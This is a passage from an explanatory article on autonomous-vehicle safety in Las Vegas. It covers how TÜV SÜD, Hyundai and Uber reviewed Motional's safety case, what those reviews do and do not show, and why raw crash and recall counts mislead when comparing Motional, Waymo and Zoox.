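Training emergency crews also helps. Motional works with police and fire departments in Las Vegas and Pittsburgh, teaching them how to identify its cars, what to do in an emergency and how to approach a car safely at the roadside. Waymo has a similar programme, which the German testing company TÜV SÜD has reviewed, according to EVMagz. Firefighters in Las Vegas may now have to deal with a Motional Ioniq that has a steering wheel, a Zoox that doesn't and a Waymo van, and call a different company for each. Nevada requires the permit holders it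 approved in August to provide a 24-hour emergency contact.

### What the reviewers of Motional checked

Motional announced that TÜV SÜD, Hyundai Motor Group and Uber each reviewed its safety case before it removed its safety operators. A safety case is a structured argument that the cars don't pose an unreasonable risk in the conditions where they will operate.

A safety case breaks that broad claim into smaller, testable ones. One might be that the car will stop safely if its main computer fails. The engineers would support this with the design of the backup system and results from tests in which they deliberately made the computer fail. A reviewer then looks for gaps in the evidence, asking whether they tested the failure in a bend as well as on a straight road, whether the same power fault could disable the backup too, and what happens if the car stops in front of a bus.

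TÜV SÜD assessed Motional's safety case programme against guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. The guidance, AVSC (2025), tells assessors to consider whether the arguments are credible and well supported, and look for gaps and uncertainties. TÜV SÜD also examined the case's structure and reviewed supporting evidence. It concluded that the programme conforms to the guidance and that the structure fits good industry practice.

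Those conclusions are about how well Motional makes and maintains its argument. TÜV SÜD didn't certify that the cars will crash less often than human drivers. It couldn't have, because the service had not started, and a crash record requires many miles on the road. At the human benchmark rate, drivers average about 265,000 miles between injury crashes. If Motional had five cars that each drove 100 miles a day, they would need almost a year and a half to cover that distance.

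The other two reviewers, Hyundai and Uber, were less independent. Hyundai owns most of Motional and builds the cars. Uber earns money when a partner's cars join its network, and it reviewed the safety case against its own guidelines, as it requires before they can join. Uber's *2025 Safety Guidelines for Autonomous Mobility and Delivery Providers* (2025) states that Uber has had an active role in the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium since early 2023, so its review and TÜV SÜD's draw on the same body of industry practice. Still, a serious crash would badly hurt both Hyundai and Uber, which gives them a reason to look closely.

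TÜV SÜD had previously spent 18 months assessing Motional's vehicle safety, cybersecurity and handling of technical faults for an earlier permit to test driverless cars in Las Vegas. TÜV SÜD noted that Motional had volunteered for the assessment, which US law didn't require. Motional has since rebuilt its software, so the assessment offers little evidence about how its current cars make decisions.

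Waymo, like Motional, has had its safety reviewed. Waymo (2025) announced in November 2025 that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes over several months. The main difference is that Waymo can now also cite hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

Motional tracks its cars' collisions, near misses, harsh manoeuvres and broken traffic rules, and compares them with the performance of expert human drivers and general crash statistics. Passengers would learn more if Motional published those results for Las Vegas than they could from another review. Modern Robotics pointed out on launch day that there was no independent record of the driverless rides yet.

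### Why incident counts don't rank the companies

Comparing the companies' safety by their number of crashes is misleading, if only because they have driven different distances. If one company has ten injury crashes in 5 million miles and another has two in 500,000, the second has fewer crashes but twice the rate.

The crashes also vary widely in severity. Companies must report contact that causes even slight damage, and in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or fixed objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. A count that treats such a bump like the July crash with the SUV is a poor measure of danger. Miles driven with a safety operator aboard also need to be considered separately.

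Recall totals are also a poor way to compare the companies' safety. Waymo's construction-zone recall covered nearly 40 times as many vehicles as Zoox's smoke recall, mainly because Waymo has a much bigger fleet. A company that looks hard for defects and reports them early may also have more recalls than one that doesn't. Zoox's federal exemption also requires it to report some events that Waymo and Motional may not have to. A fair comparison would need each company's driverless miles in Las Vegas, its crashes there sorted by severity, and a record of how often its cars blocked traffic or got in the way of emergency crews.
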